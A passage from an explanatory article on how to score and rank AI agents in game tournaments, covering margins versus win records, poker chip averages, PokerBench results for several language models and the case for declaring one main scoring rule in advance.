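which is between 0.56 and 0.92. The win ranking would therefore predict chips in new games less well than the chip ranking does. It might still be better at predicting wins.

### Margins or win records as predictors

In many sports, margins should predict later results somewhat better than win records do. Suppose the true strengths of the teams in a league, measured as their average margins against typical opponents, have a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck adds a standard deviation of 12 points to each game. After 16 games, a team's average margin has a standard error of 12/√16 = 3 points, so its correlation with true strength is

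5 / √(5² + 3²) ≈ 0.86.

Counting wins takes about 1.57 times as many games to reach the same precision when margins are normally distributed. The correlation for win records is therefore about

5 / √(5² + 1.57 × 3²) ≈ 0.80.

After 160 games the two figures are 0.98 and 0.97, so the advantage of margins matters mainly in short seasons.

Baseball analysts use the same idea in Bill James's "Pythagorean" formula, which estimates a team's share of wins from the runs it scores (*S*) and concedes (*C*) as *S*²/(*S*² + *C*²). A team that scores 800 and concedes 700 should win about 57% of its games, even if it has so far won only half.

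Games of chance with variable stakes may be different because a few huge pots can dominate a chip average, so it may be a noisy guide to later results even after thousands of hands. In Potter van Loon and colleagues' study of online poker players, ranking players by their average divided by its standard error gave a more persistent ranking over the next half-year than bb/100 did. Neither measure is a win record, and each was tested only on how well it predicted its own later ranking. Still, the result suggests that raw chip averages are a weak guide to later rankings.

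Playing style can also cause the agent that wins more chips per hand to win fewer matches. In the earlier example of long matches, agent B won more chips per hand than the steadier agent A, but A won more matches. Someone who used chips per hand to predict match wins would wrongly choose B, however many hands she had seen. In most sports the problem is smaller, because the stakes don't change from one play to the next and a team can't choose to risk 50 points on a single play.

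The Diplomacy study by Lanctot and colleagues tested rankings on games left out of the calculation, but the voting methods and Elo used only the order in which players finished. For language models, an organiser could run a direct test by ranking the models by chips and by wins in half the matches, then checking how well each ranking predicts chips and wins in the other half. Game Arena's February poker tournament, with 200 episodes per pairing scored both ways, would be a good place to start.

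### Testing poker skill with set questions

PokerBench (Zhuang et al., 2025) tests poker decisions without an opponent. A model's score is the share of 11,000 no-limit hold'em situations in which it chooses the action recommended by a solver, a program that approximates equilibrium play.

Sattiraju reports in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* that PokerBench scores correlate with win rates in head-to-head play, which is evidence that the questions measure something relevant to poker. But win rates don't measure how many chips a player wins or loses, and PokerBench scores similarly don't measure the size of an error. Folding a slightly profitable hand and calling off a whole stack with a hopeless one each count as one error. PokerBench doesn't include the expected payoff of each action, so nobody can calculate from its published answers how many chips a player would lose through these errors.

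Sattiraju gave the questions to seven language models. GPT-5 mini came first, choosing the recommended type of action 59.9% of the time, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 59.3%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 51.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came fourth with 49.1% and fell to sixth when the size of the bet also had to match. In GENSTRAT, Sonnet outscored the same Llama model by 3.26 chips per match. A comparison that is very clear on one poker-related score can therefore be reversed on another. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the games are different and Sonnet had a limited reasoning budget on PokerBench.

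Sattiraju also asked whether the questions measure a single skill. The starting point was a standard model from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))),

where θ is the ability of the language model, β is the difficulty of the question, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with a question in place of an opponent.

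When Sattiraju looked for additional abilities without defining them in advance, a single ability predicted held-out answers best. But giving each language model a separate ability for each correct action (fold, check, call or bet) improved the predictions considerably, and also splitting the questions by type of poker skill improved them further. Sattiraju concludes that a single accuracy score hides differences in how the models succeed and fail.

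The single-ability analysis gave the actual answers a typical (geometric mean) probability of 41%, and the best version with several abilities gave them 58%. This is weaker evidence for several abilities than the size of the improvement suggests, because some of the improvement comes from starting with a baseline worse than the 50% from tossing a coin. Such a poor baseline is understandable with only seven language models to estimate the properties of 11,000 questions. The groupings do contain real information, because they did better than all 20 random groupings of the same sizes.

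Separate scores also need careful interpretation. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest estimated ability on questions where the right action was to call, and the lowest on all the others, because it called indiscriminately. A player who always calls will answer every calling question correctly, even without understanding any of them.

### One declared rule or several

An organiser who declares one scoring rule in advance can include it in the agents' instructions, so that every agent pursues the objective it will be judged on. Declaring the rule also stops developers from picking a flattering score afterwards. In Axelrod's first prisoner's dilemma tournament, points, matches won and margin each produce a different winner, so three entrants could have advertised first place.

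Reporting several scores helps users with different purposes. In GENSTRAT's contract negotiation, the chip ranking correlated at 0.82 with what each model earned for itself, but only at 0.54 with the total value its deals created for both sides. A company that wants a model to negotiate with long-term suppliers may care more about that total. Several scores can also help developers find faults. If an agent wins most of its games but has a negative expected payoff, the developer can look for the decisions behind its largest losses.

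An organiser can get most of the benefits of both a single rule and several scores by naming one main rule before play and publishing enough detail for others to apply different ones. This detail would include the mean and standard deviation of the payoff, in the game's own units, and the numbers of wins, draws and losses for each pairing in each game. The main rule would decide the winner. The other scores would describe how the agents played under that rule, and they might have played differently under another.
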